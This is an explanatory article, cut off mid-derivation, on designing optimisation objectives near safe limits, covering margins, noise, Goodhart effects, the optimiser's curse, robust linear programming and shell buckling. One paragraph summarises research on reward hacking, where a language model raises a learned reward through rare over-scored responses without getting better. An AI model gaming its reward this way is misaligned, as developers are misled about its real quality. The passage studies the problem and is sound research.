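# Designing optimisation objectives with narrow safe margins

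## What a narrow safe margin is and why optimisation uses it up

Optimisation is the search for the design, setting or course of action that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Engineers use it to choose the shape of a beam, device makers to set a pump's dose, and AI developers to train models. In many of these problems, the system performs best just short of the point where it does serious harm. Making a shell thinner saves material until the shell buckles. A fusion plasma gives more power near the pressure where it becomes unstable, and a language model that answers sensitive questions fully is more useful until one of its answers helps someone do damage. The optimiser, usually a computer program, moves the system towards that point because performance improves on the way, and a small error can then carry the system past it.

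The objective is the quantity that the optimiser makes as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet however well it scores on the objective. The safe limit is the value of some outcome beyond which serious harm begins, and the safety margin is the distance between that limit and the point at which someone runs the system. Designers often cannot measure what they want, or what they want to avoid, so they give the optimiser a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in such as a learned score for harm.

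### Margins and the errors they absorb

A safe margin is narrow when it is not much larger than the errors in measurement, modelling and control. A sensor may misread the outcome, a calculation may put the limit in the wrong place, or the system may not go exactly where its controller sends it. A margin of two per cent is ample if every error is a tenth of a per cent, but too small if one of them can reach three per cent.

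American nuclear regulation ties the size of a safety margin to measurement error. Operators earn more by running a reactor at higher power, but its licence caps that power, which they calculate from the flow of feedwater into the steam generators. The rules required analysts of a loss-of-coolant accident to assume that the reactor had been running at no less than 1.02 times its licensed power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (1999), attributed the extra 2 per cent to uncertainties such as instrument error. A rule change in June 2000 permitted a smaller allowance, as NRC's *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002) explains, so a plant with a better flow meter can apply to run at slightly higher power. NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* puts such increases at less than 2 per cent. The reactor's physical limits don't change, so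 the operator uses part of the margin, which is allowed because the error it covered has shrunk.

### Why the best solution lies on the limit

Suppose the payoff from a single setting x is 20x − x², which rises to a peak at x = 10 and then falls. If the safe upper limit on x is 12, the optimiser stops at 10, so the limit has no effect and the margin is 2. If the limit is 6, the payoff is still rising at the limit, so the best permitted setting is exactly 6 and the margin is zero. A constraint that the best solution meets with nothing to spare is called an active constraint. Most safety constraints worth writing down are active, since a limit that the optimiser would stay within anyway hardly needs stating.

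At x = 6 the curve has a slope of 8, so moving the limit to 6.1 raises the best payoff from 84 to 84.79, or about 8 per unit of extra room. That rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of violation that would lead an unconstrained optimiser to choose the same point. With a penalty of 8 for every unit above 6, the maximum of 20x − x² − 8(x − 6) is at x = 6. If the penalty is only 7, the maximum moves to 6.5, past the limit. Some training algorithms adjust the penalty as they go, raising it while the system breaches the limit. Setting the penalty slightly too low can lead to a much larger breach when the payoff is a straight line. If payoff rises by 1 per unit throughout, any penalty below 1 sends the optimiser as far past the limit as it can go.

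With several variables, active constraints can also magnify an error in the data. *Thin feasible regions*, part of the documentation for the commercial optimisation program Gurobi, describes how this happens when two of them are nearly parallel. For example, if the task is to maximise y while keeping 0.001y below both x and 1 − x, the best point has y = 500. Changing the 1 to 1.01 moves it to y = 505, so an error of 0.01 in the data changes the answer by 5, which is 500 times as much. A separate upper bound on y, set below 500, would remove this sensitivity because the bound would determine the answer.

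### A worked example with noise

Running exactly on the limit makes sense only if nothing varies. Suppose instead that a controller aims at x and the outcome is x plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. Payoff rises by 1 per unit of x. A harm of size H, in the same units as the payoff, follows whenever the outcome exceeds the limit L. If the controller aims z standard deviations below the limit, the expected result is

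L − zs − H × (probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z).

Raising z by a small amount costs s in payoff for each unit of z. It also saves expected harm at a rate of H times φ(z), where φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. The best target lies where the two rates are equal:

φ(z) = s / H.

With H = 1000 and s = 1, the density must equal 0.001, which gives z of about 3.46. The system then crosses the limit about 27 times in 100,000, and the expected harm is about 0.27. Some expected harm remains because, past that point, further caution loses more benefit than the harm it prevents.

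Now suppose the designer believes that s is 0.5. The same formula gives a z of 3.66, but the designer's standard deviation is half the true one, so the target is only 1.83 true standard deviations below the limit. The designer expects harm of about 0.13. The true expected harm is about 34, and the extra payoff is 1.6. Other mistakes are less damaging, as the following figures show for a true H of 1000 and a true s of 1.

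| Designer's belief | Target's distance below the limit | Expected harm | Loss against the best target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.46 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Noise half its true size | 1.83 | 34 | 32 |
| Noise twice its true size | 6.51 | almost 0 | 2.8 |
| Limit 1 unit higher than it is | 2.46 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Harm a tenth of its true size | 2.72 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Estimating the noise at half its true value causes more than ten times as much loss as estimating it at double. It also causes far more loss than being wrong about the harm by a factor of ten. The bell curve falls so steeply in its tail that even a large change in H moves z only a little, whereas the distance to the limit is almost proportional to s. So in this example, a designer gains more from measuring the scatter of outcomes well than from working out exactly how bad the harm would be.

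Biologists have found a similar retreat from steep drops in the fitness of living things. Vercken, Wellenreuther and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff*, modelled traits that vary at random around a genetic target when fitness falls faster on one side of its peak than on the other. In the damselfly *Calopteryx splendens*, males with larger dark wing patches attract more mates but are also eaten more often by birds. Fitness peaks at a patch length of 17.52 mm, but with a standard deviation of 2 mm the best target is 16.93 mm. The model's predictions came within 17 per cent of the values measured in the field, though this is weaker support than it seems because the researchers chose the standard deviation that best fitted the field data. *Humans are not unique*, a review of difficult births in mammals, describes how a larger baby has better prospects until it is too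 big for the mother's pelvis and labour becomes obstructed. Here too, some harm remains, because a few births are obstructed even in a population close to the best average.

The operator of two Illinois power stations, Byron and Braidwood, misjudged an error much as the designer who halves s does. In 1999 the stations began using an ultrasonic flow meter to correct their older meters and recover lost megawatts. The regulator had approved the design as capable of an uncertainty of 0.5 per cent or less, according to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), though it had not reviewed this particular use. The new meters erred in the unsafe direction. NRC (2005) found that between May 2000 and August 2003 Byron's first unit ran at up to 102.62 per cent of its licensed power and its second at up to 101.88 per cent. The higher figure exceeds even the traditional 2 per cent allowance. The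 fuel cladding was not damaged, and in *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*, the operator's chief nuclear officer, Crane (2004), told employees that all four units had stayed within the criteria of their safety analyses. Presumably other conservative assumptions in those analyses left enough room.

### When small errors are harmless

Many errors in an objective do little damage, and the damage is sure to be small if the error is small for every option. Suppose the proxy score and the true value differ by at most e for every option. Let *a* be the option with the highest proxy score and *b* the option with the highest true value. The true value of *a* is at least its proxy score minus e. The proxy score of *a* is at least as high as that of *b*, and the proxy score of *b* is at least its true value minus e. Choosing *a* instead of *b* therefore loses at most 2e in true value.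 If a score for bridge designs is never wrong by more than 1 point, the design the optimiser chooses is at most 2 points worse than the best one, even if it searches through millions of designs.

A small average error in the proxy does not protect against a large loss under optimisation. Suppose there are 1,000 options, and 999 of them have true values between 0 and 10 and proxy scores that match exactly. The last has a true value of −1,000 and a proxy score of 11. The average error is only about 1, and a random choice would land on the bad option one time in 1,000 on average. An optimiser picks it every time because it has the highest proxy score. If the best alternative is worth 10, the result is 1,010 worse than it could have been.

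*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines this problem in the training of language models. Developers commonly maximise a learned reward while penalising movement away from a reference distribution, which is the model's behaviour before this optimisation. The reward's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A model can then raise its average reward by very occasionally giving a response whose reward is far too high. This changes its behaviour so little that it incurs almost no penalty, and the true quality of its responses need not improve. Whether this happens depends on how training proceeds, but a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents it.

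A sudden drop in value also makes the bound useless. Suppose the true value equals x up to a limit at 10, with a harm of 1,000 beyond it, and the designer places the limit at 10.1, an error of 1 per cent. Between 10 and 10.1 the proxy overstates the true value by 1,000, so e is 1,000. The optimiser chooses 10.1 and obtains −989.9, when it could have had 10. If the harm instead grew by 5 for each unit past the limit, the optimiser would still choose 10.1, but the true value there would be 9.6, only 0.4 below the best available.

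### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias, even when every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are each worth zero, and each has an independent, unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the disappointment rises to about twice the standard deviation, according to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Searching more options therefore tends to produce a winner with a larger error.

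Real differences between the options weaken the curse, but more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, not 0.05, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

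Near a safe limit the curse applies to estimates of harm as well. An optimiser that takes the highest payoff among the options that seem safe will favour those whose harm the designer has underestimated, because the underestimate is what let them through. Byron offers a hint of this. Crane recalled that the station's maximum output with the new meter exceeded Braidwood's, although the units are identical and nobody had expected a difference. Some of what looked like better performance was the meter's error. (Both stations later obtained an approved increase of 1.6 per cent through more accurate flow measurement, as World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves US plant uprates* reported.)

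The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how the true values vary. If true values scatter around a mean m with variance τ², and the estimate V has an error variance of σ², the revised estimate in the normal case is

m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The correction moves noisier estimates further towards the mean. When all estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, their ranking stays the same and the correction only lowers expectations. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins, one with a reliable label of 50 and nine with noisy labels, the highest of which is 60. All nine hold 45, so picking the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50. The correction's weak point is the prior because, as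 another reader objected, it is seldom obvious what the prior should be.

### Ways to state a limit

A designer who wants to keep a system safe has to express the limit in a form that an optimiser can use, and the choice of form changes the optimiser's answer. For example, a system might be run in four ways, each facing 100 equally likely cases. Harm above 10 in any single case crosses the safe limit.

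| Option | Payoff | Harm | Average harm | Cases over the limit | Average of worst 5 cases | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 30 in 5 cases, otherwise 0 | 1.5 | 5% | 30 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 100 in 1 case, otherwise 0 | 1.0 | 1% | 20 | 100 |
| C | 9 | 12 in 10 cases, otherwise 0 | 1.2 | 10% | 12 | 12 |
| D | 7 | 4 in every case | 4.0 | 0% | 4 | 4 |

A penalty is an amount subtracted from the objective when the system crosses the limit, so the optimiser may still choose to cross if the gain is large enough. It chooses A when the penalty is below 25 per crossing, B when it is between 25 and 300, and D only when it is above 300. If the objective instead subtracts an amount for every unit of harm, whether or not the harm crosses the limit, the optimiser never chooses D, because D has the highest average harm of the four.

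An expected-cost constraint limits the average harm over all cases. If the average may not exceed 2, the optimiser chooses A, and the constraint excludes D, the only option that never exceeds the limit in any single case. A chance constraint requires the system to stay within the limit with at least a stated probability. If that probability is 98 per cent, the optimiser chooses B, whose one bad case is ten times the limit, because the constraint takes into account how often the limit is exceeded but not by how much.

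Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases, here the worst 5 per cent. If it may not exceed 15, the optimiser picks C, which crosses the limit more often than any other option but never by much. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made the measure practical for investment portfolios. For the worst 5 per cent, a program minimises

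η + (average excess of harm over η) / 0.05

over all thresholds η. For B the best threshold is 0 and the result is 1/0.05, or 20. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also suggests CVaR for medical treatment policies, where the concern is rare but severe side effects. A worst-case constraint, finally, requires harm of at most 10 in every case, and only D meets it, at a cost of 4 in payoff compared with A. The thresholds matter as much as the rules: lowering the CVaR threshold from 15 to 10 would also leave only D.

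Some of these rules imply others. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of limiting a program that learns by trial and error. One link between them is that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding that number to 0.02 holds the probability to at most 2 per cent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar count of unsafe steps to turn a limit on a total into a limit on probability. The conversion is exact when later steps count as much as earlier ones. Limiting the probability to 2 per cent, however, does not hold the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.02. If 1 per cent of runs go wrong and each of those spends ten steps in unsafe states, the probability is within the limit, but the expected number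 is 0.1.

A limit on average damage gives much weaker assurance about any single run than a limit on every run does. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), a program repeatedly chooses between going left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right, which brings neither and ends the run. Under an average limit of 5, the policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. A third of its runs then exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in seven exceed 10. A policy that must keep to 5 in every run goes left exactly five times. Both policies earn 5 on average, so the stricter limit doesn't lower the reward here, though Wachi and colleagues note that stricter limits usually do.

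A worst-case rule also requires the designer to specify what can happen. In the noise example, no target would satisfy the rule otherwise, because normally distributed noise has no largest value. The designer has to choose a set of values, such as noise of up to four standard deviations, and look for a robust solution, one that meets its constraints for every value in the set. The other rules also depend on data about rare events. Someone who tests option B on 100 independent cases has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the bad outcome. B would then score zero on average harm, crossings, CVaR and worst case.

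## A linear programme that fails when its data are off by 0.1 per cent

A linear programme is an optimisation problem in which the objective is a weighted sum of the variables and each constraint sets a limit on such a sum. Companies use them to plan production, transport and investment. Modern solvers reliably find the best solution even with thousands of variables, so when that solution fails in practice, the cause is usually the data or the formulation.

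*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) takes its opening example from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programmes for testing solvers. PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387405. Nearly all the weights are numbers such as −15.79081 and −84.644257. Such coefficients usually describe a technical process or a forecast, and Ben-Tal and colleagues assume they are accurate to three or four digits at most. One weight is exactly 1, and they treat it as certain because it probably reflects the structure of the problem.

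### Why a tiny error breaks constraint 372

The solution reported by CPLEX, a commercial solver, meets constraint 372 with no slack, so the constraint is active. Eight of the constraint's variables are non-zero in that solution.

| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the solution | Product | Effect of a 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 826 | −15.79081 | 255.6 | −4,036 | 4.0 |
| 827 | −8.598819 | 6,240.5 | −53,661 | 53.7 |
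| 828 | −1.88789 | 3,624.6 | −6,843 | 6.8 |
| 829 | −1.362417 | 18.2 | −25 | 0.0 |
| 849 | −0.031883 | 174,397.0 | −5,560 | 5.6 |
| 870 | −1.712592 | 14,250.0 | −24,404 | 24.4 |
| 871 | −0.401597 | 25,910.0 | −10,405 | 10.4 |
| 880 | 1 (exact) | 104,958.3 | 104,958 | 0 |
| Total | | | 23.4 | 104.9 |

The required 23.4 is the difference between about 104,958 and about 104,935. If all seven uncertain coefficients are wrong by 0.1 per cent in the unfavourable direction, the total falls by 104.9 to about −81.5, a shortfall of about 450 per cent of the required amount. The same error in the coefficient of variable 827 alone could cause a shortfall of 229 per cent.

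All seven errors are unlikely to point the same way, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew them at random, independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 per cent. The solution violated the constraint in half of the 1,000 draws, and by more than 150 per cent in 18 per cent of them all. They report a mean violation of 125 per cent. Calculated from the printed coefficients, that is the mean for only the draws that violate the constraint. If the other draws are counted as zero, the mean is about 63 per cent.

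The constraint has an even chance of being violated because it is active, and that chance would be the same if the errors were a thousand times smaller. The violation is large relative to the 23.4 because the constraint subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. Whether this matters in practice depends on what the constraint represents. A shortfall of 105 is tiny compared with a flow of 104,958, but if somebody needs the 23.4 left over, the plan may deliver none of it.

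Other NETLIB problems are fragile too, though most are much less so. Ben-Tal and colleagues report a survey that tested 90 NETLIB problems with errors of only 0.01 per cent in the uncertain coefficients. In 13 problems, the original solution violated some constraint by more than 50 per cent, and in six of those by more than 100 per cent. PILOT4 was the worst, at 210,000 per cent. That figure must come from a different constraint, because errors this small can violate constraint 372 by only 45 per cent.

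Imprecise execution can violate the constraints just as imprecise data can. If a factory runs a process at 1.001 times the planned rate, every constraint is affected as if the coefficients for that process were 0.1 per cent larger. Measuring the coefficients more precisely would therefore not be enough unless the factory could control its processes just as precisely.

### Building the errors into the constraint

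Robust optimisation deals with such errors by changing the problem before solving it. The designer first chooses an uncertainty set, which contains every data value for which the solution must satisfy the constraints. The new problem, called the robust counterpart, is to find the best solution that meets this requirement.

In the simplest case, each coefficient lies in an interval. Suppose the constraint is

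a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b,

and the true value of each coefficient may differ from the estimate aⱼ by up to dⱼ in either direction. If xⱼ is positive, the worst coefficient is aⱼ + dⱼ, and if xⱼ is negative, it is aⱼ − dⱼ. Either way, the error adds at most dⱼ|xⱼ| to the left-hand side. All the errors can take their worst values together, so the solution is safe for every possibility exactly when

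Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

The second sum is a reserve that the solution must leave below the limit. It depends on the solution, so the solver can shrink it by relying less on variables with uncertain coefficients.

The absolute values are not linear, but a standard technique removes them. The designer adds a variable yⱼ for each xⱼ, requires −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, and replaces |xⱼ| with yⱼ in the reserve. A yⱼ larger than |xⱼ| would only tighten the constraint, so it cannot improve the solution. The robust counterpart is therefore another linear programme, somewhat larger than the original. If the objective is uncertain too, the designer can maximise a new variable t and require that t not exceed the original objective.

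This construction treats each constraint separately, so it ignores links between errors in different constraints. In an example from Ben-Tal and colleagues, x₁ must be at least u₁ and x₂ at least u₂, where the unknown amounts u₁ and u₂ are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The two amounts cannot both be 1, but the robust counterpart still requires x₁ and x₂ to be at least 1 each, because either amount could be 1 and both decisions are made before anyone knows which. A planner who can wait for some of the data can use a less conservative adjustable counterpart, in which later decisions depend on what the planner has learned by then.

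### When the errors partly cancel

Interval protection assumes that all errors may take their worst values at once. When errors are independent, some usually offset others, so a smaller reserve gives nearly the same safety. In *Robust Linear Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski derive this reserve from an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval.

Write the error in each coefficient as uⱼdⱼ, so that uⱼ measures it as a fraction of the largest possible error. The ellipsoid contains all combinations for which the sum of the uⱼ² is at most Ω², where Ω is a number the designer chooses. The errors change the left-hand side by Σ uⱼdⱼxⱼ. For a fixed sum of squares, this change is largest when each uⱼ is proportional to dⱼxⱼ, and the maximum is Ω√(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²). The robust counterpart is therefore

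Σ aⱼxⱼ + Ω√(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b.

The square root makes this a conic quadratic programme, which solvers can still handle efficiently.

If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of violating the original constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2). An Ω of 5.26 lowers this bound to one in a million, and an Ω of 6 lowers it to about 1.5 in 100 million. The ellipsoid thus gives the designer a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation, without knowledge of the errors' exact distribution. The bound is much weaker without independence. If the designer knows only that the standard deviation of the left-hand side is at most √(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²), the general bound is 1/Ω², and a one-in-a-million guarantee needs an Ω of 1,000.

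The saving grows with the number of errors. If n errors could each add 1 to the left-hand side, the interval reserve is n and the ellipsoidal reserve is 5.26√n. For 100 errors the reserves are 100 and 53, and for 10,000 they are 10,000 and 526. With fewer than 28 errors of equal size, the ellipsoidal reserve is the larger one. It would also be larger for constraint 372, at about 319 against 104.9, because that constraint has only seven uncertain terms at the original solution and one of them accounts for half the total. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend using only the part of the ellipsoid that lies inside the intervals, which keeps the same bound on the probability and never needs a larger reserve than the intervals.

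Interval and ellipsoidal protection can give very different answers. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider an artificial investment problem with 300 assets, whose expected yearly returns range from 4 per cent, for bank savings, to 100 per cent. Returns can vary more for assets with higher expected returns. Interval protection leaves all the money in the bank, because every other asset might do worse. Ellipsoidal protection spreads the money widely. In 10,000 simulated years with independent returns, the resulting portfolio gained 70 per cent on average and never less than 57 per cent. Investing everything in the asset with the highest expected return gained 99 per cent on average but lost 15 per cent in the worst simulation.

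*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) proposed a budget of errors that keeps the problem linear. The designer picks a number Γ and protects each constraint against any Γ of its coefficients taking their worst values while the others stay at their estimates. The reserve is the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|. At the original PILOT4 solution, constraint 372 would need a reserve of 53.7 for a budget of one error, 78.1 for two and 88.5 for three.

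To avoid checking every group of Γ coefficients, the solver can choose a threshold z and compute

Γz + the total amount by which the values dⱼ|xⱼ| exceed z.

The smallest result over all non-negative thresholds equals the sum of the Γ largest values. The CVaR formula in the previous section works the same way. A budget of Γ also protects against many cases where more than Γ coefficients are wrong, since the errors are seldom all at their worst. For n independent, symmetric errors, the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), so the budget needed for a given level of safety grows only with the square root of n.

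### A production plan for two drugs

Ben-Tal and colleagues illustrate the method with a company that makes two drugs from an active agent extracted from either of two raw materials. The company has $100,000 to spend. A kilogram of raw material I costs $100 and contains 0.01 grams of the agent, and a kilogram of raw material II costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. A gram of the agent therefore costs $10,000 from material I and $9,995 from material II. The optimal plan is to buy 438.8 kilograms of material II and make 17,552 packs of the first drug, for a profit of $8,820.

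The content of material I may differ from its stated value by 0.5 per cent, and that of material II by 2 per cent. If material II is 2 per cent weak, the company can make only 17,201 packs, and its profit falls to about $6,900. A 2 per cent loss of output cuts profit by over a fifth because the profit, like the total in constraint 372, is a small difference between two large amounts. If strong and weak batches are equally likely, the average profit is about $7,850, since the plan does not use the extra agent in a strong batch.

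The robust counterpart replaces the agent content of each material with its lowest value. A gram of the agent then costs $10,050 from material I and $10,199 from material II, so the solution switches to material I. The new plan is to buy 877.7 kilograms and make 17,467 packs, for a profit of $8,295 for any contents within their ranges. That is 6 per cent less than the profit calculated for the original plan, but more than the original plan earns on average.

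Most of that benefit comes from changing the material. Suppose the company buys material I but plans on its stated content, with no reserve. It earns about $8,772 if the content is as stated and $8,290 if the batch is weak, provided that it can make fewer packs. The average of the two, about $8,530, is higher than the robust plan's $8,295. The reserve is worth paying for when the company must deliver the planned number of packs. Robust optimisation never allows a constraint to be violated, so it can be needlessly cautious when a small violation does little harm.

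### The price of robustness

Ben-Tal and colleagues report that making solutions robust to errors of 0.1 per cent worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent in every one of the NETLIB problems, including PILOT4. PILOT4 therefore had solutions that were almost as good as the fragile original and could withstand the errors, but a solver that treats the data as exact does not take robustness into account when it chooses a solution.

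Bertsimas and Sim measured how much value was lost under different budgets in a packing problem with 200 items. The task was to choose the most valuable selection that would fit within a weight limit when each item's weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10 per cent. Full protection against all 200 errors reduced the value by 5.5 per cent. A budget of about 37 errors reduced it by 1.54 per cent and kept the chance of exceeding the weight limit to at most 0.57 per cent. Much of the value lost under full protection was therefore lost to guard against combinations of errors that were very unlikely to occur.

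Making a design robust can worsen its performance with exact settings far more when the design depends on precise cancellation. One example is an antenna made of a disc and nine rings, whose signals must combine to form a narrow beam. With exact settings, the best design stays within 0.059 of the desired beam pattern, which has a height of 1. Protecting the design against errors of 1 per cent in the settings raises that figure to 0.082, an increase of nearly 40 per cent. But with errors of that size, the unprotected design misses the desired pattern by more than 500 on average, so its advantage with exact settings is of no practical use.

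### Fragility that comes from the formulation

Some of the fragility in NETLIB may come from how people formulated the problems. A linear programme in standard form consists of equations whose variables cannot be negative. It has a strict interior if some solution makes every variable positive. Without a strict interior, certain variables must be zero in every solution, and a tiny change in the data can leave no solution.

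For example, suppose that x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, and that no variable can be negative. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives x₃ = 0. If rounding changes the second 1 to 0.999, x₃ would have to be −0.001, so the problem has no solution. Facial reduction repairs this by finding the variables that must be zero and removing them. Here it removes x₃, which leaves two identical equations, and then deletes one of them. The reduced problem has the same solutions as the original, but it can still be solved after a small change in the remaining right-hand side.

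Many NETLIB problems have this defect. In *On the behavior of Lagrange multipliers*, Haeser, Hinder and Ye (2019) tightened the bounds on the variables very slightly in 93 problems, and 64 of them, including PILOT4, no longer had a solution. In *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming*, Im and Wolkowicz (2023) found no strict interior in 37 of 67 problems. They suggest that many such cases could come from the common practice of rewriting a variable that may be negative as the difference of two non-negative ones, which creates the same defect in the dual problem that solvers use to check optimality.

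Im and Wolkowicz tested the repair on a NETLIB problem called brandy, which facial reduction shrinks from 193 equations in 303 variables to 155 in 260. They added 100 different sets of random errors, of about one part in a billion, to the coefficients. The solver succeeded on only 11 of the 100 altered versions of the original problem, but on 97 of the reduced ones. It succeeded on all 100 altered versions of a transportation problem that, unlike brandy, had a strict interior.

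This is good evidence that formulation alone can make a problem extremely sensitive, but it doesn't show that formulation is what makes constraint 372 sensitive. Im and Wolkowicz tested whether the solver could still find a solution after the problem was slightly altered, whereas Ben-Tal and colleagues tested whether the old solution still met the altered constraints. PILOT4 was not among the 67 problems. Facial reduction also removes only variables that are zero in every solution, and the seven behind the sensitivity of constraint 372 are all positive. Unless the constraint itself turned out to be redundant, it would still involve subtracting one large number from another. It makes sense to apply facial reduction first and then form the robust counterpart, which then doesn't have to protect redundant constraints. The robust counterpart can't protect an equation with an uncertain coefficient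 on a non-zero variable, because no fixed solution satisfies the equation for every value of that coefficient.

### Starting on the safe side

A designer who doesn't want to impose a hard requirement can put rare disasters into the objective at a price. The optimiser then minimises

f(x) + γp(x),

where f is the ordinary cost, p measures the risk of disaster and γ is its price. For both terms to matter, γ has to be roughly 1 divided by the risk at the best solution. If that risk is about one in 100,000, the price is about 100,000. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, show that the choice of starting point can then decide whether a common algorithm finds the answer at all.

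The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the objective from random samples and moves downhill by the slope times a step size. Lam and Meesena illustrate the difficulty by looking for a value that a standard normal variable Z rarely exceeds. If the allowed probability is one in 100,000, the answer is about 4.26, and it minimises

x + 100,000 × (average excess of Z over x).

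At x = 0, the slope is about −50,000, because Z exceeds 0 half the time. Above x = 4.26, the slope is always between 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.0001, the algorithm jumps from 0 to 5 and then moves back by less than 0.0001 per step, which takes more than 7,000 steps. With a step size of 0.00001, it doesn't overshoot, but by x = 4 it advances by only about 0.00002 per step. Starting from x = 10, it can use a step size of 0.01 and get close to the answer in about 600 steps.

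Lam and Meesena's simulations of a problem of this kind show the same divide. They tried many starting points and step sizes, and counted a run as successful if it was within 0.1 of the answer after 2,000 steps. No step size worked from the unsafe side unless the run started very close to the answer. With a tuned step size, every start they tried on the safe side succeeded with high probability.

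A start counts as safe if its risk is no greater than the risk at the best solution, apart from factors that grow slowly as disasters become rarer. From such a start, the number of samples needed also grows slowly if the algorithm samples rare events efficiently. Importance sampling, one such method, simulates disasters more often than they really occur and corrects for this by giving each one less weight. Without efficient sampling, even a safe start can fail. In the simulations, ordinary sampling needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable.

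Lam and Meesena also prove that in some problems an unsafe start requires an exponentially growing number of samples, whatever non-increasing step sizes the designer fixes in advance. This holds even when the algorithm knows the slope exactly. The theorem doesn't cover methods that adjust their steps to what they observe, and in the one-variable example a simple search by repeated halving would avoid the problem. The results also assume a convex objective, which has no separate valleys where the algorithm could get stuck. A safe start is still an easy precaution when the designer knows a cautious setting, because it makes a stable step size much easier to find.

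### Errors outside the uncertainty set

The guarantee of a robust solution applies only to data inside the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues make this an assumption of the method, under which the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences if and only if the data lie in the set. They defend using a set instead of a probability distribution by arguing that a single planning problem has one true set of data, so there may be no meaningful distribution to estimate. In PILOT4, the 0.1 per cent figure was a judgement about how many digits of the coefficients to trust.

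A designer unsure how large the errors can be may enlarge the set, much as bridge engineers make bars 30 to 50 per cent thicker than their calculations require. Ben-Tal and colleagues also describe a version of the robust counterpart that limits how fast violations may grow as the data move outside the set. Both precautions reduce performance somewhat, and the second requires the designer to judge how much violation is tolerable.

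The drug company's robust plan depends on material I staying within 0.5 per cent of its stated content. If a batch were 2 per cent below its stated content, the profit would fall to about $6,850, slightly less than the original plan earns from a weak batch of material II. The investment example depends on returns being independent. If a common shock pushed every asset's return to the bottom of its range in the same year, the spread portfolio would lose about 9 per cent, while money in the bank would earn 4 per cent. That combination of returns would lie outside the ellipsoid, even though each return would be within its own interval.

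## Thin shells: structures made fragile by optimisation

The solution to PILOT4 in the previous section met its constraints only if the data were exact. A thin shell can similarly depend on having an exact shape. A shell is a thin curved wall, such as the side of a rocket's fuel tank. It often fails by buckling, which means it suddenly crumples under compression even though the material is strong enough to carry the load.

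A thin wall strongly resists compression within its own surface but bends easily. As the load grows, the wall stores energy while hardly changing shape. Buckling turns this energy into bending, and a thin wall has to bend a long way to absorb it, so the collapse is sudden and large. *Buckling of Shells* (Bushnell, 1981) describes a 38-metre steel water tower in Belgium that collapsed while being filled for the first time in 1972, after the conical part of its tank buckled.

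### Why real shells fall short of theory

For a perfect cylinder compressed along its axis, theory gives a buckling stress of about 0.6Et/R, where E is the stiffness of the material, t the wall thickness and R the radius. A steel cylinder whose radius is 1,000 times its wall thickness should therefore withstand about 120 megapascals. Real cylinders carry much less. According to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), some early test cylinders buckled at 10 per cent of the theoretical load, and results varied widely even when one researcher tested nominally identical cylinders.

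Small flaws in shape explain most of the gap between theory and tests. A thin cylinder can buckle in many patterns of small waves, all at nearly the same load. A slight dent anywhere on the surface probably resembles part of one of these patterns, and it deepens as the load rises. A dent of a given depth is a larger fraction of a thinner wall's thickness, so the gap widens as R/t grows. Spheres under outside pressure behave similarly, but flat plates do not, because they can carry more load after they buckle.

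### Koiter's relation

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out in 1945 how the collapse load depends on the size of a flaw. Budiansky and Hutchinson (1966), in *A Survey of Some Buckling Problems*, a report funded by NASA, apply the theory to shells that have a single buckling pattern. After a perfect shell buckles, the load it can carry is

P/Pc = 1 + b(δ/t)².

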